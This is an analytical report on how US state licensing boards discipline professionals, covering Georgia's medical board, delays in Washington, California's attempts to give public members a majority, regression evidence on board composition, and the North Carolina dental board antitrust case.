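Georgia's board has 13 physicians and 2 public members, plus a physician assistant who advises but cannot vote. Public members therefore hold 12.5% of the seats, counting the non-voting one. When the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts compared the board with 68 other state medical boards in 2020, 60 had a larger share of public members. The Federation of State Medical Boards recommends that public members make up at least 25% of a board, and 33 of the 68 met that standard.

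Georgia's low rate of discipline may be partly due to its board's low share of outsiders. Oshel told The Hospitalist that the differences between states reflected variations in enforcement, domination of boards by physicians and inadequate budgets. The auditors thought that public members might be more willing to act, and listed the board's composition among several possible causes of Georgia's low rate.

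But doctors hold most of the board seats in Alaska and Ohio, as they do in Indiana, so their majority cannot explain why the strictest board disciplines eleven times as often as the most lenient. It might still explain why discipline is light nearly everywhere, but neither the ranking nor the earlier study of board membership can test that.

We can learn little from the smaller differences in membership. Georgia's legislature added a public member in 2017, and the board took 17 serious actions that year, 8 in 2018 and 11 in 2019. This is a weak test, because one extra vote on a board with 13 doctors could hardly have changed many outcomes. Tennessee's board gives outsiders a quarter of its seats and disciplines about three times as often as Georgia's, but the two boards differ in many other ways.

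Wisconsin's experience suggests that it matters which doctors a governor appoints, as well as how many. If Wasserman is right, a board can become much stricter when its new members want it to, without any change to who must hold a licence. But the change may not last, because the next governor can appoint different people.

### Georgia's missing money

Georgia's doctors pay far more in licence fees than the state gives their medical board. In fiscal year 2019 the board sent about $6.7 million in licence fees to the state treasury. The state budgeted $2.1 million for the board the next year, or 31% of that amount. The board also keeps some administrative fees, but its total spending fell from $3.4 million in 2018 to $3.0 million in 2020. It asked for an in-house medical director to review complaints about quality of care and did not get one. Budget cuts then left it without an operations director,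 a legal services officer and one of its six investigators.

The auditors recommended that the board's fees be spent only on its own work. Legislators had not agreed to this by June 2026, when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published an investigation of the board. By then the board had a backlog of hundreds of cases. In a 2025 analysis, it found that staff in almost every division would need to work double or triple shifts each day to keep up.

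Jason Jones, the executive director, had asked to expand the staff from 44 positions to 71. Lawmakers approved two, mainly to handle new licensing duties. Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, a retired surgeon, said the board was doing its best with what it had, but such a large increase was hard to achieve in one year. After the new ranking came out, Jones told Teegardin that he would ask for 25 positions.

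Oshel thinks a lack of resources probably explains all or much of Georgia's rank. It must explain some of it, because a board cannot discipline doctors it has not investigated. But many of Georgia's lenient decisions came after the investigation was over, including the 17% of cases that ended in a private letter of concern in 2020. Issuing public reprimands instead in some of those cases would have cost more in lawyers and hearings, but a shortage of investigators did not prevent this.

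The case of John Chung, a dermatologist who mainly practises in Georgia, also raises doubts about whether money is the whole explanation. He operated there on a 13-year-old boy with enlarged breast tissue, a condition that usually goes away without treatment. In October 2025, North Carolina's medical board, which also licensed him, found that the surgery had left the boy disfigured and should never have happened. Chung made his North Carolina licence inactive. Tennessee had already reprimanded him in a separate case. Georgia had taken no public action against him by June 2026, although its law allows the board to discipline a doctor whom another state has disciplined. The board could have started with findings that another state's regulator had already paid for. Chung did not respond to the newspaper's interview request.

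The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that Georgia's medical board rarely punishes poor care. The board issued 28 disciplinary orders against physicians in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Over those three years, it sanctioned only eight doctors for substandard treatment, one of them for care given a decade earlier. North Carolina, which has about as many doctors, issued more than two dozen citations or public letters over standards of care in a single six-month period. Many of those letters were probably mild, but patients can read them, while Georgia's letters of concern are confidential.

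One surgeon's Georgia profile lists six malpractice payments worth more than $10 million and no public discipline. Such payments are an imperfect guide to substandard care, but Georgia law requires the board to review them for signs of it. The newspaper asked for the board's malpractice database in August 2025 and received it in May 2026, but significant payouts appeared to be missing.

### What Georgia's board doesn't hear

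The board also had trouble getting information, which money would not solve. In 2020, Georgia law required only malpractice insurers and the doctors themselves to report potential problems. Of the 68 other boards, 65 had broader requirements, which most often covered hospitals. Georgia's board members told the auditors they were frustrated that a hospital system had known about sexual misconduct and not told them. They eventually learned of it another way. Unlike more than half of the other boards, Georgia's could not fine anyone for failing to report.

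Officials in several other states told the auditors that vague reporting rules had brought in many complaints that did not deserve investigation, including hospital reports about staff who were habitually late. If broader reporting led to many such complaints, it could lengthen the backlog of a board that already has hundreds of cases waiting. The auditors recommended that the board specify what people should and shouldn't report.

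The Data Bank's automatic alerts are a cheaper remedy. Oshel and Steinbrook found that 32 boards had no physicians enrolled in 2023, and only seven had enrolled nearly all of theirs. They say that all seven except Wyoming's were among the twenty highest-ranked boards, but in their table Massachusetts ranked 38th, Florida's osteopathic board ranked 28th, and Wyoming ranked 13th. Three of the others were too small to rank. Alerts do not seem to make boards strict, but they are probably worth buying, since a board can't act on a suspension it doesn't know about.

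A board may let a doctor return to practice even when it has information about sexual misconduct. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that the Georgia board had let two-thirds of the doctors it disciplined for sexually violating patients practise again. The board spent a year reviewing its handling of these cases, then released a one-page statement with three bullet points that emphasised educating doctors. The newspaper also reported that the board had investigated Paul Harnetty but never publicly disciplined him. He moved to Wyoming, where a court convicted him of sexually assaulting patients. Because of the board's secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether it ignored strong evidence against him or had too little to act on.

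The audit led to some changes. In 2021 the General Assembly passed legislation on reporting sexual abuse by doctors. But a follow-up by the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts in May 2023 concluded that the board needed to do more, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the board had fully carried out few of the recommendations. Three years later, patients still could not rely on the board's website. Teegardin (2026), in *Why you will have problems checking out your Georgia doctor*, found that a doctor's public profile omitted a felony conviction that the law required it to show.

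### Delay in Washington State

Georgia's backlog matters because doctors usually keep working while complaints against them are pending. The ranking does not measure delay, since a suspension counts the same whether it comes after three weeks or three years. Boards with high discipline rates can also be slow. Arizona's M.D. board ranked 11th in 2021–2023, but *Arizona Medical Board's slow response endangers patients* (Fischer, 2026) describes a new report that found the board was taking too long to handle complaints and putting patients at risk.

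Washington's M.D. board ranked 9th, with a discipline rate almost five times Georgia's. In January 2022 it received a complaint of sexual misconduct against Mark Mulholland, an obstetrician and gynaecologist in Richland. *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct* (Hiruko, 2026) reports that two more patients complained in 2023 and a fourth in 2024, all describing irregularities in pelvic examinations. One wrote that he had asked whether she masturbated, then touched her in a way that felt "sexual and not medical". Mulholland told the board's investigators that he had not behaved inappropriately.

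The board filed formal charges in April 2025, more than three years after the first complaint, and did not restrict his licence until September 2025. In February 2025, another woman saw him with no way of knowing about the four earlier complaints. She later complained of sexual misconduct during that visit.

At least 84 patients have sued over his care since the allegations became public, but some of them may have seen him before anyone complained, so that number does not measure the harm done by the delay. The February 2025 visit is better evidence of that harm, if her account is true, because the board already had all four earlier complaints.

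A board has some reason to be cautious after a first complaint. A pelvic examination is intimate even when a doctor does it properly, there may be no other witness, and suspending every doctor after one complaint would end innocent people's careers. But this argument weakens with each similar complaint from a different patient, and by the end of 2024 the board had four. It could also have considered a milder measure, such as requiring a chaperone, although patients would then depend on the chaperone being present and willing to speak up.

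The board's slowness after it had filed charges is harder to defend, because it had already decided that the evidence justified charges and only had to tell people. Washington law requires it to notify the media when an investigation leads to formal charges, so that patients can decide for themselves. Hiruko (2026), in *Washington Law Says to Alert the Public When Doctors Are Accused*, found that the board waited six weeks to announce the charges against Mulholland. He continued to see patients, and one patient alleges that he abused her during those weeks. The board announced charges against 12 other physicians only after their cases had ended, and all 12 kept their licences in the meantime.

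## California's failed attempts to give public members a majority

California's medical board has seven public members out of 15, one short of a majority, while Georgia's has only two. Between 2021 and 2023, California legislators considered three bills that would have given public members a majority, but enacted none with that provision. Consumer Watchdog said in *Doctor Lobby Guts Bill to Make Medical Board More Accountable to Public* (2021) that the earliest bill would have created the country's first medical board with a public majority.

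The governor appoints all eight doctors and five of the public members, and legislative leaders choose the other two. In March 2023, the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions, and Economic Development's *Background Paper for The Medical Board of California* listed six doctors, six public members and three vacancies. So the doctors had temporarily lost their majority without a change in the law. The public members were three lawyers, a media executive, a former Los Angeles city councilman and a life coach. One of the lawyers, Kristina Lawson, was the board's president.

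### The 2021 bill

California's licensing boards expire unless legislators renew them, usually every four years, in a process called sunset review. A renewal bill has to pass in some form, so reformers like to attach their proposals to it, and opponents can threaten to hold it up. In May 2021, Senator Richard Roth amended one such bill, SB 806, to add two public members to the medical board, which would have given it nine public members and eight doctors (Colliver, 2021, *Tensions Mount Over Bill To Revamp The Medical Board of California*). The bill would also have raised doctors' two-year licence fee from $783 to $1,150, let the board recover investigation costs from doctors it disciplined, and created an independent monitor of the board's enforcement.

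Patient advocates wanted a public majority because they thought the board was protecting doctors. KFF Health News' *Doctors’ Lobby Scores ‘Major Victory’ on Bill to Hold Physicians Accountable* reports that in fiscal year 2019–20 the board received 10,868 complaints and revoked 35 licences. Another 96 doctors surrendered theirs, and 278 received probation or a reprimand. As in Georgia, low rates alone do not prove leniency. But the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers talked of overhauling the state’s embattled medical board. Did they?* reports that the newspaper's investigation found the board had repeatedly let doctors accused of negligence keep practising and harming patients, some of whom died. Eserick Watkins, a public member of the board, reviewed a year of its cases and told lawmakers that it had settled 84% of them and tended to keep doctors in practice without real rehabilitation.

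The California Medical Association (CMA), which represents about 50,000 doctors, argued that the board, like other state boards, needed the expertise of the profession it regulates. It said the fee increase would burden practices that were struggling to survive the pandemic. It also thought the enforcement system was broken and that more money would entrench it. The CMA complained in *CMA secures amendments to remove damaging provisions from medical board sunset review* (2021) that no Senate policy committee had examined the changes.

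The complaint about procedure was fair, because Roth had added major reforms only about two weeks before the Senate had to vote. The argument about expertise was weaker, because all eight doctors would have kept their seats. The board would still have had their knowledge, though they would have lost their majority. The extra fee came to about $184 a year, less than 0.1% of the average family doctor's wage in California.

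Eight days after Roth introduced the changes, he removed the public majority and cut the new fee to $863. The CMA says he negotiated these amendments with it after doctors contacted their senators. Roth told KFF Health News that the association's influence was not the reason for the smaller fee, and that the board had failed to justify the larger one. But the California Legislature's analysis of his next bill fits the CMA's account better. It says he reduced the fee because of significant opposition from doctors and the threat that SB 806 would fail on the Senate floor.

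The association had spent $18.6 million on lobbying since 2011, on this and many other issues, and had given money to the governor and all but one of the 119 sitting legislators. It was also representing its members' views. In a 2024 Medscape survey of 1,023 doctors, about 73% did not want more non-doctors on their state's board and 12% did, according to a summary by Becker's ASC, *Physicians want nondoctors off state medical boards* (2024).

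In June 2021 the medical board itself voted to support SB 806 only if legislators restored both the public majority and the full fee increase, Consumer Watchdog reported. Howard Krauss, a doctor on the board and a former CMA trustee, said that in eight years he had never seen a decision that pitted the doctors against the public members, but that the "optics" of a public majority might help.

Legislators did not restore either provision. The final law renewed the board for two years instead of the usual four, created the monitor and gave the board back its power to recover costs. The board had lost that power in 2005, in a deal that won the CMA's agreement to the previous fee increase.

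A second attempt, AB 2060, failed in 2022. In its *Legislative Wrap Up 2022* (2022), the CMA says it defeated the bill in its first house. That year it also sponsored AB 1636, under which doctors convicted of sexually assaulting a patient permanently lose their licences. The association thus supported severe punishment for the worst offenders when the law fixed the penalty, but objected to giving public members control over cases in which the board has discretion.

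### The 2023 bill

By 2022 the board was close to insolvency. It started the 2022–23 fiscal year with $6.6 million, and only because the state's Bureau of Automotive Repair had lent it $10 million. About three-quarters of its spending went to enforcement. Unlike in Georgia, where the state keeps most of the fees doctors pay, California's board could spend what it collected, but legislators had set the main fee below what an outside study said the board needed.

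Roth tried again to add two public members in his next renewal bill, SB 815. Legislators removed the proposal on 12 July 2023, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2023). The CMA had a clear interest in the removal, but its role is less well documented than in 2021. It still opposed the bill in August, after the proposed public majority was removed, so it must have had other objections.

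The bill also reopened an argument about the standard of proof. In California, the board needs clear and convincing evidence to discipline a doctor. It wanted a lower standard, which would require it to show only that misconduct was more likely than not. Forty-one other states use that standard, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Patients Win Voice In Medical Board Doctor Discipline*. Roth offered a compromise that would apply the lower standard to reprimands and probation and keep the existing one for suspension and revocation.

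The board's staff objected that this would be unworkable because the board does not choose a sanction until after a settlement or a hearing, so investigators would not know which standard of proof they had to meet. A judge could perhaps have recorded how well the evidence proved each allegation, leaving the board to limit the sanction accordingly. But the compromise might have encouraged the board to use probation whenever the evidence of serious misconduct was good but not overwhelming. Staff recommended asking for either the lower standard in every case or no change, and legislators left the standard as it was.

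The fee doctors pay did go up, to $1,151 every two years in January 2024, and it will rise to $1,255 in January 2027. The Medical Board of California expected the increase to bring in more than $20 million a year once it took full effect.

Patients gained a bigger role in the process. The board must now ask to interview the patient, the patient's representative or whoever complained before it closes a complaint about quality of care. Legislators delayed this requirement until six months after the board received funding for new staff. Alka Airy had campaigned for the requirement after her sister died waiting for a lung transplant. In Consumer Watchdog's *California Senate Passes Bill To Strengthen Medical Board Oversight of Doctors*, she says the board closed her complaint without speaking to her, although she had obtained records that the hospital withheld. Patients can also give the disciplinary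 panel a statement about the harm they suffered.

Other changes limit the discretion of all board members, both doctors and members of the public. The Medical Board of California must automatically suspend doctors convicted of certain felonies and revoke their licences once the conviction is final, although a doctor can request a hearing to seek a lighter sanction. Most doctors who have lost their licences for misconduct must wait five years before applying to get them back. A doctor who pressures a patient not to testify, or refuses without good reason to attend an interview with investigators, commits a further offence.

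The board seems to have pushed less for a public majority in 2023 than in 2021. The amendments its staff recommended in August 2023 covered the standard of proof, staffing and several technical points, but not the two extra public members. The law now authorizes the board until 1 January 2028, so legislators will have to consider another renewal bill before then.

### What the enforcement monitor found

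SB 806 barred anyone who represented doctors or patients from serving as the enforcement monitor. Robert Fellmeth, who runs a public interest law centre at the University of San Diego, predicted that the restriction would produce "a professional do-nothing". The state chose Alexan RPM, a business and technology consulting firm. Its lead reviewer was an accountant who had audited state agencies for many years.

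In its *Enforcement Monitor Final Report* (2023), Alexan RPM repeated four findings from earlier that year. The board had too little money and lacked medical experts in the necessary specialties. There were too few investigators, and they did not work closely enough with prosecutors. The investigators worked for the Department of Consumer Affairs and the prosecutors for the attorney general, and since the end of 2018 the two groups had communicated directly only in approved joint investigations.

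These findings were useful, and the first supported the board's case for higher fees. But the monitor lacked the legal expertise to judge whether the board's disciplinary decisions were right, so it did not examine the reformers' main complaint, that the board was too lenient.

The monitor selected 37 complaints about deaths and serious injuries that the board had closed without a field investigation, but could get the documents for only 19. It found that staff had followed the board's policies in cases where patients died, which is little evidence of whether the policies themselves were good. The board kept files for only a year if it had found no problem, so a reviewer often could not have checked whether staff had closed a case too readily. Alexan RPM recommended keeping the files for longer.

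### Where a public majority could have made a difference

Doctors would have kept much of their influence over discipline in California even with nine public members on the board, because a medical expert's opinion would still have determined whether a complaint about the standard of care went forward. Board members get involved at the end, when they approve a settlement or decide what to do after a hearing.

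The board's members decide disciplinary cases in two panels. If the board had divided all 17 members between the panels, only one panel could have had a public majority. The two extra public members would still have made it harder for doctors to win a vote, but they would not have guaranteed public members control of every case.

Krauss's experience suggests that public members and doctors rarely disagree about cases. If he is right, a public majority would not have changed any result in eight years. But the public members may have voted with the doctors because they deferred to them on medical questions, or because they saw no point in opposing a majority they could not beat. With a majority of their own, they would have less reason to go along for lack of votes, but they might still defer on medical questions.

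### Comparing each board with itself

The best American evidence on whether public members make boards stricter comes from Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*. They used records from 65 boards for 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. Simply comparing boards with many public members to boards with few would be misleading, because a state that appoints more outsiders may also have tougher laws or a more critical press. Law and Hansen therefore looked at what happened when the same board changed. Their model is:

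*y = α + Rβ + Xγ + T + B + ε*

Here *y* is the number of disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, *R* is a set of board characteristics, such as staffing and the share of public members, and *X* is a set of state conditions, such as income. *T* accounts for changes that affected every board in a given year, and *B* accounts for characteristics of each board that stayed the same throughout. *α* is a constant and *ε* is the unexplained variation. The coefficients of interest, *β*, give the effect of each board characteristic.

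Suppose a board raises its share of public members from 20% to 30%, and its discipline rate rises by 1.5 actions per 1,000 doctors. If the rate rises by 1 at otherwise similar boards with unchanged membership, the model's estimate of the new members' effect is the remaining 0.5.

The table gives the main results, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. On average, the boards took 7.05 actions of all kinds per 1,000 doctors a year. Of these, 2.85 removed a licence through revocation, suspension, surrender or similar means.

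| Change in the board | Effect on all actions per 1,000 doctors | Effect on licences removed per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One more board member per 1,000 doctors | +1.14 (±0.71) | +0.33 (±0.24) |
| One more full-time staff member per 1,000 doctors | +0.28 (±0.31) | +0.05 (±0.12) |
| Becoming independent of the rest of state government | +1.66 (±1.76) | +0.52 (±1.06) |
| Ten-point rise in the share of public members | +0.50 (±1.09) | +0.13 (±0.44) |

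Law and Hansen conclude that boards discipline more doctors when they are larger, better staffed or independent, and that public membership makes no difference. They call a board independent if it can discipline doctors without consulting another part of the state government, even if doctors control it.

Only the result for board size is firm. The effects of staffing and independence on total discipline pass only a looser statistical test, and neither factor clearly affects licence removal. The result for board size is also hard to apply to a large state. In Georgia, one more member per 1,000 doctors would mean adding about 55 people to the board.

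Law and Hansen's estimate of the effect of public members is positive but very imprecise. A ten-percentage-point rise in their share might have increased discipline by as much as 1.6 actions per 1,000 doctors or reduced it by as much as 0.6. Law and Hansen did not find that public members make boards stricter, but they could not rule out a substantial effect.

Their data also contain no board with a public majority, and in 2003 only four boards had more than 40% public members. This supports Allensworth and Gallagher's argument that research on boards dominated by doctors cannot show what public members would do if they were in charge. In the model, equal increases in the public share have the same effect. But going from 47% to 53%, as California proposed, could matter much more than going from 20% to 26%, because public members could then outvote the doctors.

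Law and Hansen acknowledge that their data do not vary enough to test the influence of outsiders if boards decide by simple majority. But they believed that most boards needed near-unanimity, which would give even a few public members real influence. They cite no voting rules to support this, but if they are right, the study is a better test of public membership than it first appears, and a bare majority would have changed less than California's reformers hoped. Britain's General Medical Council, where lay people and doctors hold equal numbers of seats, is a closer test of what happens when doctors cannot outvote lay members.

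An older study by Andrew Dolan and Nicole Urban reached the opposite conclusion. Using data from 1960 to 1977, they found that boards disciplined doctors more often when non-doctors played a larger part. Law and Hansen point out that boards faced much less public scrutiny in that period, and that Dolan and Urban did not compare each board with itself over time. Without that comparison, Law and Hansen also found that boards with more public members took more of the milder actions, such as reprimands. The link disappeared when they included the comparison, which suggests that the link came partly from other differences between the states.

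### A contrary claim and its footnote

More recent work appears to contradict Law and Hansen. McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues (2023) write in *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* that severe discipline is more common where boards include members who are not doctors, have adequate money and staff, and are independent of government. If true, this would be important evidence for a public majority.

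The footnote for this sentence says only "Id.", meaning the same source as the previous note. That note cites a study of 280 cases of serious misconduct and two editions of Public Citizen's ranking of state boards. It does not cite Law and Hansen, even though the list of characteristics closely resembles the ones they tested. A study of individual offenders is unlikely to compare boards. The rankings show how often each board acts, and the recent edition recommends appointing members without conflicts of interest, but a recommendation is not evidence that such members are stricter. Without a clearer source, the claim does little to weaken Law and Hansen's result.

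McIntosh and colleagues have other reasons for wanting more public members. They cite research from other fields in which diverse groups considered the facts more carefully and made better decisions. They also drew on a panel of 40 board members and staff, from about half of the country's medical boards, who rated possible reforms. This is a reasonable case for including outsiders, but their target is the 25% recommended by the Federation of State Medical Boards, a share California exceeded long ago.

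### Who public members are and what they do

People disagree about how much public members should know about medicine. Wojcieszak (2021), in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, found that public members made up at least a quarter of the voting members on nearly half of all boards. More than half of these public members had no measurable medical background, and he discusses the need for them to have some, especially in patient safety. Medical knowledge might make them harder to intimidate. But someone who has spent a career in hospitals may see a case much as a doctor would, which could defeat the purpose of having public members. Nevada guards against this by excluding anyone who helps run a medical facility.

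*Public Members* (2002), an article in the Journal of Medical Regulation, reports that most observers thought public members usually voted the same way as doctors but asked different questions. In Colorado, a woman complained about her treatment during a miscarriage. The doctors on the panel concluded that her care had been medically correct, but the public members pointed out that her doctor had shown little understanding of what she was going through. This led the board to send him a confidential letter about it, though not to discipline him publicly.

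Joseph Leming, a former president of Virginia's board, described a hypothetical case, based on ones he had seen, in which a doctor kept half of his patients' painkillers for himself. The doctors on the board thought this was wrong but not terrible, since the patients had still received some medication, while the public members were appalled by the betrayal of trust. Such discussions impressed Leming enough that he lobbied for more public seats. His example suggests that a few outsiders can make doctors reconsider, which would partly explain why the two groups so often end up voting together.

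Professional members can also influence public members. Thea Graves Pellman, a public member in New York, said that outsiders easily start to think like the professionals and become afraid to criticise people they will be having lunch with. She called this the "suborning of the public member". A public majority would not prevent it, but shorter terms or separate training might. Public members also have a lot to learn, and some spend 40 hours a month or more on board work. A Presbyterian minister who served as a public member in Colorado was so lost at first that he took an eight-week course in medical terminology.

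Some boards have adopted reforms without giving up their medical majority. For *Learning from Leading Peers*, McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2025) interviewed one person from each of seven boards that had recently introduced policies to protect patients, such as special procedures for sexual misconduct cases. All seven said staffing and the use of data were important, and three said change needed a leader with the authority to push it through. One described a panel that had not found patients credible enough to justify acting against a fellow doctor. A public majority is meant to prevent such decisions, but this board responded by changing its procedures and training its members.

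These accounts make staffing and leadership look more important than the balance of seats. But four of the people interviewed were current or recent executive directors, three were doctors who had served on their boards, and none was a public member. McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois also did not measure whether the new policies led to stricter discipline.

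## North Carolina's dental board and enforcement against competitors

While the medical boards in Georgia and Tennessee drew criticism for doing too little, North Carolina's dental board got into trouble for overreaching when it drove cheaper, non-dentist competitors out of the teeth-whitening market. The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), which settled when a board run by practitioners counts as part of the state.

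### The letters

In most states the governor chooses board members, but North Carolina's dentists elected six of the eight members of the board that regulated them. Those six had to be practising dentists. Hygienists elected a seventh member, and the governor appointed one "consumer". No public official could remove an elected member.

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 people without dental licences were offering the service for less, some from kiosks in shopping malls, and dentists started complaining to the board. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, few of the complaints warned of harm to customers, and most were mainly about the low prices. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

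A dentist on the board ran the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. The consumer member could not have outvoted six dentists, but might have asked why so many of the complaints were about price.

From 2006, the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters on official letterhead to non-dentists who whitened teeth and to manufacturers, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against offering whitening, and advised mall operators to consider evicting whitening kiosks. Non-dentists stopped offering the service in North Carolina. The state's dental law did not mention whitening, which did not exist when legislators wrote it. The board could have adopted a formal rule, with approval from a commission whose members the legislature appoints, or asked a court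 to stop the non-dentists, as any resident could, but it did neither.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, filed a complaint against the board in 2010. An administrative law judge found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. The commission agreed and rejected the board's safety defence, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists was safe. It ordered the board to stop sending the letters and to tell the recipients that they could ask a state court to rule on their rights. After losing in a federal appeals court in 2013, the board asked the Supreme Court to hold that antitrust law did not apply to it.

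### When a board counts as the state

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Allensworth, whose work the Supreme Court cited in its decision, said on the Institute for Justice podcast *ShortCircuit363* (2025) that private dentists who agreed to shut out the kiosks would have formed an illegal cartel. The board argued in its defence that its members had acted as the state.

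States often restrain trade, since every licensing law keeps some people out of a job. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about California's controls on raisin sales, the Supreme Court decided that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to stop states from regulating. State legislation is therefore immune from the Act.

Immunity is harder to justify when the state hands its power to someone else, because a state cannot simply give a cartel permission to break federal law. In such cases, the Court's two-part test from 1980 requires the state to have clearly adopted a policy of displacing competition and to actively supervise the body that carries it out. City councils need to pass only the first part, because they answer to voters, have general powers and have no private interest in fixing prices.

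The dental board argued that, as a state agency, it did not need supervision to have antitrust immunity. The Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the need for supervision depends on the risk that members will pursue their own interests, whatever the state calls the board. He reasoned that ethical standards can blend with commercial motives in ways that even the professionals find hard to notice, and he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. So if a "controlling number" of a board's decision-makers are active in the market it regulates, the board has immunity only under active state supervision. North Carolina's board did not claim to have had such supervision.

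Kennedy said that the right amount of supervision would vary, and that a state need not manage a board day to day. But he listed some fixed requirements. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must have the power to veto or change it, and cannot be active in the same market. An unused power to intervene is not enough. Private trade associations that exercise a state's regulatory power must meet the same test, so the test would also apply to AI companies that a state allowed to regulate one another.

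Under the ruling, states may still have boards with a majority of practitioners. An unsupervised board loses its antitrust immunity, but a plaintiff still has to prove that it broke antitrust law. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* (2025) overstates the decision when it describes almost all state dental boards as violating the Court's standards.

### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, thought the board was plainly immune because the legislature had created it, given it powers and called it a state agency. He did not defend the dentists' motives, and he accepted that professions had often used licensing for their own benefit. But states were already putting dentists on dental boards before 1890, and he saw no sign that Congress had meant to interfere. The raisin programme in *Parker* had also existed to help the growers,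 who had to ask for it and approve it. This is a good argument about what *Parker* meant, because the Court in 1943 had not asked whether the growers controlled the programme.

Alito also expected the new test to cause confusion. He asked whether a "controlling number" had to be a majority, or could be a minority that usually got its way. The Court did not say whether "active market participant" included a dentist who stopped practising while on the board and returned afterwards, or an orthodontist who never whitened teeth, so states would have to guess.

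Alito's broader objection was that regulators can be captured in many ways, so looking only at who sits on the board is a "rather crude test". The medical boards' record supports this, since some of their failures came from legislators who withheld money or hospitals that withheld information. The test can still catch obvious cases, though. Under Alito's rule, the teeth whiteners would have had to rely on state courts and politicians, but Kennedy noted that North Carolina's officials may not even have known what the board was doing.

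Alito also warned that states might have to replace the practitioners on their boards with people who knew less about the profession. Accountants on a dental board would have no reason to favour dentists, but they would not know much about dentistry. The majority had left states free to avoid this problem by keeping the dentists and having someone else check their decisions.

### What states changed

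States mostly took that option. Two years after the ruling, the National Association of Attorneys General described new laws in five states.

| State | Who reviews the boards | What they review |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Office of Administrative Hearings | Decisions by health boards that a state secretary refers to it |
| Mississippi | Governor, secretary of state and attorney general | Regulations that boards propose |
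| Montana | Commissioner of labor and industry | Actions that may restrain competition |
| Ohio | An office under the governor | Actions that the board or anyone affected refers to it, except discipline of individual licensees and some licence denials |
| Tennessee | Head of the department that houses the board | Rules and other actions that may unreasonably restrain trade |

Some of these laws would have helped the teeth whiteners more than others. In Ohio, anyone who received a threatening letter could have asked for a review. Mississippi's law would have helped less, because its commission reviews proposed regulations and North Carolina's board had avoided proposing one. Montana presumes that the commissioner has approved an action if 30 days pass without a written decision. This presumption can be challenged, but it seems hard to reconcile with the Court's requirement that the supervisor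 actually decide.

NASBA's *The US Supreme Court's Decision in NC Dental Board* (2015), written for state accountancy boards, says that some states had proposed changing who sat on their boards, and warns against "knee-jerk reactions". But the Pacific Legal Foundation compared state laws from just before the ruling with those ten years later and found that no state had reduced practitioners' share of its dental board. Practitioners, including hygienists and other licensed dental workers, held about 85% of the seats on average. Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee and Wyoming had no public members.

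Four states instead increased practitioners' share of board seats. Michigan and North Dakota each added two practitioners, and Georgia added six. Texas cut its board from 15 members to 11, mostly by removing three of the five public members, which raised the practitioners' share from 67% to 82%. In North Carolina, practitioners still hold seven of the eight seats. A legislative subcommittee there responded to the ruling in 2016 by recommending antitrust training for board members, according to slides from the North Carolina General Assembly.

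The threat of lawsuits has had some effect. Allensworth told the Institute for Justice that she had seen board lawyers cite the dental case to stop members from doing something. But she said few people had sued, and the National Association of Attorneys General found that boards had won several of the early cases. In the first two years, the federal antitrust agencies brought only one more case of this kind, against a Louisiana board that had set minimum fees for property appraisals.

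A board can also ask legislators to restrict competition on its behalf, and the laws they pass are immune from antitrust challenge. Tennessee's legislature raised the supervised experience required of addiction counsellors from 1,500 hours to 3,000 and then to 6,000, about three years of full-time work. Allensworth believes that boards are behind such laws. Even leaving those laws aside, she thinks antitrust suits would have defeated very little of the bad regulation she saw.

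### Ten times more likely to act

Allensworth's best-known figure on enforcement against outsiders comes from a much smaller profession, Tennessee's alarm-system contractors. In her book, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she writes that their licensing board was ten times more likely to act on an allegation of unlicensed work than on a complaint about quality or safety. She told the Hoover Institution (2026) that she had read a year of disciplinary decisions by a set of boards, and that the difference was tenfold "in some cases". Marginal Revolution reports that she found similar patterns at the boards for auctioneers, cosmetologists and barbers, but gives no multiples for them. The tenfold figure should therefore not be applied to licensing boards in general.

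The comparison also ignores how many complaints of each kind are valid. Unlicensed work is easy to prove, because a person either has a licence or doesn't, while a customer's complaint may be a quarrel over a bill. Suppose a board receives 100 complaints of each kind, and acts on 50 about unlicensed work and 5 from customers. If all the complaints about unlicensed work are valid but only 20 of the customers' complaints are, the board has acted on half of the valid complaints about unlicensed work and a quarter of the valid ones from customers, which is a twofold gap rather than a tenfold one. For the gap to disappear, 90 of the 100 customer complaints would have to be invalid.

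That seems unlikely at the alarm board, because customers complained of poor installation, building code breaches and salespeople who exploited the elderly. Board members themselves gave these abuses as the reason for having a licence. Yet Allensworth told the Hoover Institution that members dismissed such cases as business problems or as one person's word against another's. Complaints about unlicensed work usually came from licensees, much as they had in North Carolina.

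The board showed the same priorities in its treatment of a handyman who had installed a camera system from Sam's Club, a discount store, for his neighbour and advertised the service on his business card. The board's staff said that he hadn't known he needed a licence, would not do it again and had done it only once. A member answered "that we know of", and the board fined him $1,000, the maximum. Tennessee's medical board, meanwhile, was giving second chances to doctors who had sold prescriptions.

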